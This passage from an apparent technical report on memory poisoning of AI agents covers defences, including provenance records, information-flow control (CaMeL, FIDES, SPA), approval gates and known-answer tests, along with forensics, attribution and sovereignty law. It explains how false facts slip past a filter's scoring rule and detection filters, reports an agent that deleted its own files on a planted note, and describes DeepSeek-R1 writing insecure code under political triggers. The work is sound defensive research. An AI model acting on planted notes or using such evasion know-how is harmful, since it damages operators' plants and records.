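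AM-Sentry's middle level has a weakness that matters for slow manipulation. It calculates a vulnerability score

V = t × (1 − o),

where t is the type of entry (1 for an instruction, 0 for a fact) and o is a score for its origin (1 for the user, 0 for an unknown source). It rejects any entry for which V is 0.6 or more. For a fact, V is always 0, so a false service interval from an unknown sender passes. The entry also needs a usefulness score above 0.4, but a model that rates it as essential and completely unreliable still gives it 0.6.

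Filters designed to detect prompt injection also miss many memory-poisoning attempts. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. The best detected 68 per cent of attempts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless inputs, while another wrongly flagged 53 per cent. The researchers then adapted three of the filters to memory poisoning, which improved two of them modestly and made the best one slightly worse.

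### Record where each entry came from

A note's provenance record should include the note's original source, the time, and every later change, along with the person or program that made it. Summaries often drop a claim's source, so the software has to keep this record outside the note's text. When the research agent merges two notes, the software should link the new note to both originals.

The links between an agent's output and its sources have to last beyond the session. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that saved a financial forecast from a document on the first day and used it in a report on the fourth. The tracking software kept the forecast's origin on record between sessions, so a defender could trace the report back to the document.

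Mentioning the source in the note and trusting the model to be careful is not enough. Xu and colleagues tested notes that described their outside origin in words, with no software limiting their use. The attack succeeded in 29 of 30 invented cases with notes from one summarising model and in all 30 with notes from another.

If a summary presents a web page's suggestion as the user's own habit, provenance shows where the suggestion came from. It also helps staff find every note that came from a bad document. It does not reveal that an intruder has altered a genuine test file, because the record still correctly names that file as the source. Tamper-evident storage can reveal that an entry changed, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that it cannot show whether the content is harmful. The paper recommends keeping version histories, setting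 expiry dates and being able to restore earlier versions. The main drawbacks are the extra storage and the work of adding sources to old notes.

### Let untrusted content inform but not authorise an action

An agent can treat a web page as a reason to investigate without treating it as permission to act. Xu and colleagues built a gate, which is ordinary software that checks each proposed action against the provenance of the notes behind it. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

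a(q) ≤ min{a(o₁), …, a(oₙ)},

where q is the claim, o₁ to oₙ are the sources that support it, and a is their level of authority. An agent may read a file because of outside information alone. To make a purchase, change a password or do anything else with an outside effect, it needs a recorded confirmation from the user.

With intact records, the gate stopped every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests and allowed confirmed ones when the agent had the right notes to support them. When 20 per cent of the provenance information was missing, it still stopped the attacks, but only 81 per cent of legitimate actions went through. Forged records were more dangerous than missing ones, since about 9 per cent of attacks succeeded when 10 per cent of confirmations were forged. The confirmation log therefore belongs on a separate system where programs can add entries but not change them.

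A workable rule for the two example agents is that outside content may add a test or inspection but may not cancel or postpone one. A supplier's bulletin could lead the utility agent to schedule an early inspection, but an engineer would have to approve a longer gap between services. An attacker could still trigger unnecessary inspections that waste the operator's money, so inspections added because of outside content need a budget limit.

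The gate also checks actions one at a time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully cover series of low-risk actions that add up to serious harm. A gate that checks each postponed service separately could miss the larger risk of postponing forty, so the utility still needs its caps on totals.

### CaMeL, FIDES and SPA

Information-flow control applies the same idea to everything an agent reads and produces. Each piece of data carries a label, and software works out the label of anything derived from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the rule for data z derived from x and y as

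ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is the label and ⊔ combines two labels into one that is at least as restrictive as either. If T means trusted and U means untrusted, then T ⊔ U = U. A maintenance proposal based on ten trusted sensor records and one web page is therefore untrusted.

Under this rule, an agent that reads outside documents would soon have nothing trusted left to act on. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it works as follows:

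1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside documents and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. The software tags each value with its sources and with the people or programs allowed to read it.
4. Before each tool call, a rule for that tool checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

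With CaMeL, a hidden instruction in a supplier's bulletin cannot add a step to the agent's program, but the bulletin can still supply a wrong number. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's design. Its planning model chooses each step as the work proceeds. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. A separate model can extract a limited answer from a variable, such as a date. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Under the same rules, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used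 GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1.

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, and proposes attaching them to the memory entries. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, also keep labels from one request to the next. In their example, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. SPA's planning model commits to a complete plan without access to any saved values, and the software then checks the labels on every step.

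Only four of 949 attacks on SPA in AgentDojo succeeded without the label checks, and none succeeded with them. But the checks also blocked much legitimate work that depends on outside data. They cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. In a version that spreads each task over several requests, the checks reduced attack success from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent and task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent.

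In these results, the label checks stopped a handful of attacks but cut SPA's usefulness by nearly half. They may help more against slow manipulation, because Girrens and Wang say the attack they used is a weak test of delayed memory poisoning. SPA also ran on a small model that could not revise a rejected plan, which may explain part of the difference from FIDES. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code.

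However good the models become, a label only describes where a value came from. Costa and colleagues give a search of a company database as an example of a trusted source. If an intruder uses an employee's account to falsify a fatigue result there, the false figure carries the same label T as the true one, so a rule based only on labels will treat them the same way. If the manufacturer labelled its own test files as untrusted, the research agent could do very little. Labels still make an attacker's work harder, because a false web page is no longer enough and the attacker needs access to a trusted source.

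### Compare important conclusions with an independent reference

To find a false value in a trusted record, staff need evidence from outside that record. Before the research agent drops an alloy, the manufacturer can repeat the fatigue test on metal kept from the same batch. Before the utility agent postpones a service, a technician can measure the pump's vibration with a handheld meter. The technician should write the result down before looking at the database and keep it outside the database.

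Using a second AI model to check the first is cheaper than a fatigue test and protects against misreading, but the second model is not an independent reference because it reads the same file. Suppose each model misreads 2 per cent of test files, independently of the other. If the file is accurate, both will be wrong only 0.04 per cent of the time. If an intruder has changed the file, both will report the false figure about 96 per cent of the time (0.98²).

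A second model that screens incoming text cannot reliably recognise a false statement from its wording. PromptArmor, one of the filters Dash and colleagues tested, uses a 70-billion-parameter model for this screening. It detected 84 per cent of attacks with conspicuous signs, such as explicit commands or heavy repetition, but only 43 per cent of those that looked like legitimate content. Torres and colleagues tried the same method with an OpenAI model, which detected 85 per cent of commands but only 6 per cent of politely worded requests and false facts. A second model becomes useful for checking the data if it reads something the attacker cannot change, such as the test rig's own log.

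Physical checks are expensive, so the manufacturer must choose them carefully. If it tests 200 alloys a year and repeats 20 of the tests at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching a single false result and about a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. Random checks therefore work better against widespread falsification than against a state that wants one particular alloy rejected. To guard against targeted falsification, the manufacturer should repeat the test whenever losing the alloy would cost far more than the test. A reference also can't reveal errors smaller than its own margin of error, and an attacker who can reach the handheld meter or the spare metal can defeat the check.

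### Repeat tasks with known answers

To detect changes in the agent's own judgement, which physical checks don't reveal, staff can give it the same tasks every week and compare its answers with ones they have verified themselves. The research agent might rank ten well-studied alloys, and the utility agent might plan maintenance for pumps that engineers have recently taken apart.

The test should run on a copy of the agent and its current memory, so that the questions and answers do not enter the real agent's memory. If the test always uses the same records, a lasting change in the answers must come from the memory, the model or the surrounding software. The test can therefore expose a planted note, or an old one that starts to affect the answers after a model upgrade. It cannot detect changes to the live records, so the utility also needs a second set of tasks that use live data and fresh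 measurements.

Coverage is a bigger problem, because a false note about one pump rarely affects answers about another. A utility that has 500 machines and tests the agent on the same 25 every week covers 5 per cent of them, but it could cover them all in 20 weeks by testing a different 25 each week. Finding dormant entries requires tasks set in the unusual circumstances that would trigger them, such as the end of the financial year or a major flood. Engineers have to write these tasks and keep the answers up to date. They also have to repeat each task several times, because a language model's answer may change by chance.

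### Require approval where an error cannot be undone

Some actions need a person's approval every time. For the manufacturer, these include publishing an invention in a patent application and throwing away test specimens. For the utility, they include cancelling the test of a safety device and scrapping a machine. The agent should not be able to take such actions until someone has time to review them properly.

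The person approving a proposal needs to see the original records and an independent measurement as well as the agent's summary. Otherwise the approval only confirms that the proposal fits the same false data the agent used. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval can lead to "confirmation fatigue", but they don't measure it. At three minutes each, 40 requests a day would take two hours, and few engineers would read the fortieth as carefully as the first. The utility can measure engineers' attention by occasionally including a deliberately wrong proposal, which the software will not carry out even if an engineer approves it.

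All seven protections can stop working without anyone noticing, so staff should look for signs of failure at regular intervals.

| Protection | Sign of failure in the research agent | Sign of failure in the utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on changes | An alloy passes its latest test date | A pump passes its latest service date |
| Limits on memory | Memory holds a paper's claim as a fact | Memory holds a service interval |
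| Provenance | Staff cannot trace a note to a paper or test file | A note about a machine has no source or date |
| Limits on authority | The agent moved an alloy down because of one outside paper | The agent postponed a service because of one bulletin |
| Independent reference | Nobody has retested a rejected alloy for months | Handheld readings match the database to the last digit, as if copied |
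| Known answers | Rankings change with the same files and model | Staff keep editing the expected answers to match the agent's |
| Approval | Reviewers approve a deliberately wrong proposal | Engineers approve requests within seconds |

### A test over many sessions

Published benchmarks offer a starting point for testing the protections together. MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, already follows a planted item through as many as 60 sessions. Girrens and Wang divide 97 tasks into two to five requests each, so that later requests depend on saved results. Neither benchmark changes a value gradually over months. An owner can add that in a test of its own, which for the utility would have these steps:

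1. Copy the agent, its memory and a year of records to a separate network where its tools have no real effect. Check a sample of the records against independent measurements first.
2. Simulate a year of work in about 250 sessions, in date order.
3. Prepare five manipulations: a single false statement, a claim split over several notes, an entry that matters only at the end of the year, a reading that drifts by 0.2 per cent a week, and a false value entered from a trusted employee's account.
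4. Run the year with and without each manipulation, and with and without the protections.
5. Ask someone who knows the protections to revise the manipulations, then repeat the runs.

Tests need to include manipulations revised in response to the protections, because an intelligence service with access to the network may be able to study those protections before it acts. Each manipulation also needs many separate runs, because one that fails a few times may still succeed.

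Harm is the cost of the agent's decisions in a year with manipulation minus their cost in a year without it, under the same protections. Delay is the time from the first false value to an alarm that staff confirm. Delay figures have to include runs in which nobody finds the manipulation. If staff find it after an average of 90 days in four runs and never find it in the other six, reporting a delay of 90 days would be badly misleading, because the median delay is more than a year.

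Lost usefulness is

1 − S₁ / S₀,

where S₁ is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly in an honest year with the protections, and S₀ is the share without them. For SPA's label checks on AgentDojo, this gives 1 − 29.0/53.0, or about 45 per cent. The utility should also record how many hours its staff spend on checks and approvals.

Suppose the test gives the following results for false values entered from a trusted employee's account. The figures are invented.

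| Protections | Harm in a manipulated year | Median delay | Tasks correct in an honest year | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | More than a year | 94% | None |
| Memory limits and source labels | $100,000 | More than a year | 90% | 5 hours |
| The same, plus monthly handheld readings | $20,000 | 45 days | 90% | 25 hours |

The handheld readings prevent a further $80,000 of harm per attack and take 20 extra hours a month. At $60 an hour they cost $14,400 a year, so they pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is above 18 per cent a year. Few utilities could justify that expense for manipulation alone, although the readings would also reveal faulty sensors. If technicians took readings only before the agent postponed a service, the work might fall to 4 hours a month, or $2,880 a year. The threshold would then be 3.6 per cent, if a further test showed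 the same reduction in harm.

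## Investigating a suspect agent, naming the attacker and recovering

A technician opens a pump that the utility agent has rated sound and finds the bearing nearly worn through. The utility needs to find out why the agent was wrong, but the agent may destroy evidence by continuing to work. Yang and colleagues describe each state of an agent's memory as an update of the previous one, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that the update may delete old entries or merge new details into them. After a few more sessions, a false note that misled the agent may no longer exist in its original form.

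### The order of the investigation

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the memory, the logs, the records the agent read, and its model version and settings. Stop the automatic deletion of old logs and backups.
2. Limit the agent's powers. It may still propose work, but a person must approve each proposal using other records.
3. Trace the doubtful decision back to the notes and records behind it.
4. Rerun the decision without the suspect data.
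5. Search for other notes and decisions that used the same source.

Old backups can hold the only remaining evidence of an intrusion. Yoder and colleagues report that in several BRICKSTORM cases the intruders had removed their backdoor, and investigators found it only in backup images. Because these intruders also read administrators' email, staff should discuss the investigation by phone or through new accounts.

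*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deleted its own working files. The audit traced the deletion to a stored note, and the note to outside text that had presented the deletion command as a maintenance rule. When an agent has read many notes, software can narrow the search. *AttnTrace* (2025) tested a tool on a medical-records agent that had retrieved 50 texts, three of them malicious, and the tool identified the malicious texts with high precision and recall. The malicious texts contained specially optimised triggers, so a plain false statement may be harder to find.

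To test whether a note caused the decision, investigators remove it and repeat the task. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, score the influence of a note m as

I(m) = h(y) − h(y₋ₘ),

where h measures harm, y is the original answer and y₋ₘ is the answer without the note. If h is 1 when the agent postpones a necessary service and 0 otherwise, a note that alone caused the postponement scores 1. But if two false notes each suffice to cause it, removing either one changes nothing, and both score 0. Investigators should therefore also remove all the notes from one source together.

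MemAudit combines this score with a check for notes that contradict similar ones. Tan and colleagues tested it on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, each with three models, after planting false entries that made up 15 to 20 per cent of the memory. Attacks succeeded 50 to 83 per cent of the time before the clean-up. Afterwards, they succeeded 10 per cent of the time in one of the six combinations of agent and model, and never in the other five. Using reruns without the contradiction check left success rates of 28 to 48 per cent.

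When planted entries made up about a quarter of the memory, attacks still succeeded 40 to 87 per cent of the time after the clean-up, because the false entries supported one another. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory in such cases. A low overall share may be misleading, since even if only 1 per cent of the notes in a memory are false, they could be nearly all of its notes about one pump.

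The harm in these tests, such as the purchase of a particular product, was also easy to recognise. A false service interval looks like a correct one, so the utility needs a verified figure before it can score the reruns. It also needs to know which notes the agent retrieved at the time. If nobody logged them, investigators can repeat the search only if they have a copy of the agent's memory from that date.

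### What 90 days of logs leave out

Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations, reports that espionage intrusions in 2025 went undiscovered for a median of 122 days (Kutscher, 2026), so 90 days of logs would miss the first month. BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, and for one of that length the logs would miss the first 303 days. In many of those cases, the evidence of how the intruders got in no longer existed.

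Short logs can also lead investigators to restore data to a false value. If an intruder lowers a pump's stored vibration readings by a further 0.2 per cent each week, the readings fall to 91.8 per cent of their true value after 43 weeks and 89.4 per cent after 56. An investigator who has only the last 90 days of logs at that point sees a fall of 2.6 per cent. If the investigator treats the oldest logged reading as accurate and corrects the rest to match, the data will still be about 8 per cent too low.

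Kutscher recommends keeping logs in central storage for well over 90 days. An agent's logs need not cost much to store. If the utility agent runs ten sessions a day and each produces 2 megabytes of requests, retrieved notes and tool results, three years of logs take up about 22 gigabytes. The utility should keep the logs and the edit history of its sensor records on a separate system, because they contain much that a spy would want.

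### Error, model bias, crime or state action

A reading that disagrees with a fresh measurement may be a typing mistake, so investigators should compare at least four explanations before they accuse anyone.

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Mistakes in both directions, or a repair or recalibration on the same date | Repeat the measurement and ask whoever entered the figure |
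| Model bias | Accurate records, but a slanted answer even with an empty memory | Change irrelevant details in the request, and try another developer's model |
| Crime | A way to make money, such as a ransom demand, a changed payment address or a supplier who gains | Check payments, contracts and offers of stolen data |
| State action | Long access, little interest in money and similar intrusions at comparable organisations | Compare findings with the national cybersecurity agency |

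The explanations can overlap, for example when a criminal sells a stolen account to an intelligence service.

Suppose the manufacturer finds that someone used the account of an employee on leave to lower three test results for the same alloy. Investigators can then update the probability of each of the four explanations. They multiply its probability before the discovery by the chance of finding such evidence if it were true, then divide the result by the sum of all four products. The figures here are invented.

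| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 90% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Model bias | 8% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Crime | 1.5% | 5% | 27% |
| State action | 0.5% | 20% | 37% |

State action is now the most likely single explanation, but its probability is still below 50 per cent. The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. For a maker of kitchen equipment, the starting probability of state action might be 0.05 per cent, and the same evidence would raise it only to about 5 per cent.

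### The DeepSeek-R1 code finding

Model bias can look like sabotage. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests by the US security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system instructions. Some versions named a type of customer, a place or a political group, all irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model, and ran the published model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

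Without any such details, 19 per cent of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Another language model graded the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it was 91 per cent accurate in judging whether the code was vulnerable.

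Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 vulnerable answers. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The concentration of effects on subjects sensitive in China is stronger evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

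The finding does not show that anyone intended the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect and considers deliberate training for insecure code unlikely. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet them may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. Its code for those groups could have become worse as a side effect. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence from the developer, such as training instructions or internal messages.

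The manufacturer can use the method if its research agent recommends a weak encryption library. Engineers can repeat the request without the design notes, and they can also change the customer's name and country. If the recommendation changes with the country, the model is a more likely cause than altered records.

### Evidence for naming an attacker

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation, and with what confidence. Technical evidence includes malicious code, network addresses and the attackers' working hours. Intelligence evidence includes intercepted messages, informants and seized servers, and governments rarely publish all of it. Political evidence includes who gains from the operation and whether its timing fits a dispute. It can guide a search, but many states may benefit from the same delay to a victim's work.

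The BRICKSTORM investigation shows the limits of technical evidence for naming an attacker. The intruders copied sensitive servers mostly between 01:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in Beijing but also in Singapore and Perth. They used commercial privacy services and probably a relay network of hacked home and office routers. Yoder and colleagues found no control domain that appeared at more than one victim. They describe the groups involved as having suspected links to China, and they treat UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as separate groups, although others consider them the same.

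Shared tools make attribution even harder. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, describes a largely automated attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 that used two publicly available agent frameworks. Dream, the Israeli firm that reported the attack, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Taiwan confirmed that an AI agent had carried out an intrusion but did not name a source.

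An attacker may also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Data manipulation may leave less evidence than malware, since an edit made through a stolen account appears under an employee's name.

Legal and intelligence work can sometimes establish more about who is behind an attack. Lee writes that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network that a group of contractors ran. The group worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. This connects the contractors to the state but does not show which client, if any, ordered a particular intrusion.

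A good attribution separates how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. US intelligence agencies use "very likely" for a probability of 80 to 95 per cent and "high confidence" for a judgement based on strong sources and reasoning. The utility might have high confidence that someone falsified its records, moderate confidence that a known group did so, and low confidence that a government gave the order. It can replace stolen passwords without knowing whether a government was responsible, but a government considering sanctions must settle that question. The public may still never agree on the answer, as with the disputed origin of fast16.

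### Whether false data breaches sovereignty

If a state is responsible, its operation may have broken international law. The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 book by a group of legal experts. Jensen (2018), who was one of them, explains that the manual records their opinions and has no legal force, though more than 50 states took part in meetings to discuss drafts. Under its Rule 14, a state is responsible for a cyber act that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation, even if the act causes no physical damage.

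The dispute is over which acts breach an obligation. Rule 4 prohibits cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. According to Schmitt and Vihul's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, the experts agreed that the rule covers remote operations that cause physical damage or a loss of function that requires physical repair. It also covers interference with a government's essential functions, such as elections and tax collection. The experts could not agree on whether it covers lesser losses of function.

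Some lawyers deny that such a rule exists. According to Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, two US defence lawyers, Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, argue that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, such as those against force and coercive intervention. Corn and Taylor point out that states apply it differently to air, sea and space, and have long tolerated spying. Schmitt and Vihul reply that the rules for air and sea are based on territory being inviolable, with some exceptions. They also cite international court judgments that found breaches of sovereignty without finding force or intervention.

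National statements differ as much as the lawyers do. *Sovereignty*, compiled by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, quotes many of the statements issued up to 2021. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. The table interprets how four positions would apply to the invented cases, assuming that a state's responsibility has been proved.

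| State | Its test | Pump worn out by false records | Alloy rejected because of a false test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Any cyberattack by a state on French systems | Breach | Breach |
| Germany | Physical effects or loss of function above a minimum level | Probably a breach if the damage is more than negligible | Probably not |
| Czech Republic | Significant physical damage, serious disruption of infrastructure, or disruption of essential government functions | Only if the damage is significant | Doubtful |
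| United Kingdom | Breach of another rule, such as the ban on intervention | Not for that reason alone | Not for that reason alone |

Costa Rica treats sovereignty as a binding rule that a state can breach by causing physical damage or loss of function, regardless of who owns the equipment. Israel listed the competing considerations in 2020 but did not take a definite position.

Legal tests based on damage are poorly suited to slow manipulation, because the systems keep working and each change is tiny. Germany excludes negligible effects, but it is unclear whether a year of negligible changes can add up to a breach. The ban on intervention may not cover these cases either, since it generally requires coercion, and it is hard to coerce a victim who does not know that anything has happened. The legal scholar Assaf proposes defining intervention to require more than the "mere manipulation of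 data". A state that falsifies records instead of cutting off the water may therefore also reduce its legal risk.

### Public disclosure or quiet observation

If the utility watches an intruder for a while instead of blocking the account at once, it may discover which other records the intruder changes and who else is affected. Investigators can make this safer by moving real decisions to a clean copy of the agent and leaving the manipulated one running without any effect on the plant.

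Observation has a cost, which the utility can estimate as

C = d × (h + s),

where d is the number of days, h the expected daily harm from false data and s the expected daily loss from stolen information. A working decoy reduces h almost to zero but does nothing about s, and it may fail if the intruder notices a change in routine. The manufacturer should therefore end the observation quickly if the intruder can still copy new alloy designs. The utility should not observe at all if it cannot rule out danger to people.

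Disclosure can help other victims find the same intruder. Mandiant, for example, published its search rules for the BRICKSTORM backdoor after several customers had found it by scanning their backups with such rules. But publication also warns the attacker, who may install a new backdoor, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did while one victim was responding to the breach.

The utility can tell the national cybersecurity agency and the pump's maker in confidence, remove the intruder, and then publish technical details without naming a state. Taiwan took a similar approach when it confirmed an intrusion without naming the source. The law may set a deadline for reporting, so lawyers need to be involved from the first day.

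### A worked recovery

The utility must remove the intruder and correct the records before it restores the agent, which would otherwise read the same false data again. It should also avoid restoring whole servers from backups, because a backup image may contain the backdoor. Copying only the notes onto newly installed software is safer.

In this invented example, investigators discover the manipulation on 1 June 2026 and date the earliest false reading to 10 March 2025. Of the utility's monthly snapshots of the agent's memory, the one from 1 March 2025 looks like the last trustworthy copy. Staff compare 60 of its entries with invoices and handheld measurements and find no false ones. However, if 5 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Staff therefore check every entry about safety devices and reserve pumps. If they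 find a false one, they go back to an earlier snapshot.

The agent has added 6,000 entries since 1 March 2025. Provenance records allow staff to sort them:

| Entries added since the snapshot | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from falsified records | 300 | Leave out |
| Derived from those entries | 900 | Leave out |
| No recorded source | 800 | Leave out until someone confirms them |
| Unaffected sources | 4,000 | Replay in date order |

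Without provenance records, all 6,000 would belong in the third row.

In Yang and colleagues' notation, replay starts from the snapshot Mₛ and applies

M′ₜ = U(M′ₜ₋₁, τ′ₜ),

where τ′ₜ is the record of session t without the suspect material and M′ₜ is the rebuilt memory. This is less exact than replaying bank transactions. The update U often uses a language model, which may write a different note the second time, and an old session record may contain conclusions that the agent drew from false notes. The utility should replay outside facts, such as completed repairs and new machines, and let the agent draw its conclusions again.

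Staff then review decisions already acted on. Suppose 140 maintenance decisions used the suspect entries. The restored agent repeats each one with corrected records, and engineers examine those that come out differently. They also check every decision about safety devices, even when the result is unchanged, starting with tests that may never have taken place. Staff can reschedule work that hasn't started, but they must assess each completed overhaul or missed service separately.

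### What recovery cannot restore

A restored research agent may find that it wrongly dismissed a refinement to an alloy, but the manufacturer generally cannot add that refinement to a patent application it has already filed. It has to file a new application with a later date, and a rival may have filed in the meantime. If the original application has been published, withdrawing it will not make its contents secret again. The manufacturer cannot make a stolen alloy recipe secret again either, and unlike a stolen password, the recipe may take years of research to replace.

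The utility's pump in the earlier example ran for 15 weeks after it needed a service, and correcting the records does not repair the bearing. An agent restored from the March 2025 snapshot would also be wrong about the pump's condition, because its notes predate the extra wear. An engineer has to inspect the pump and enter its current condition before the agent can plan the next service.
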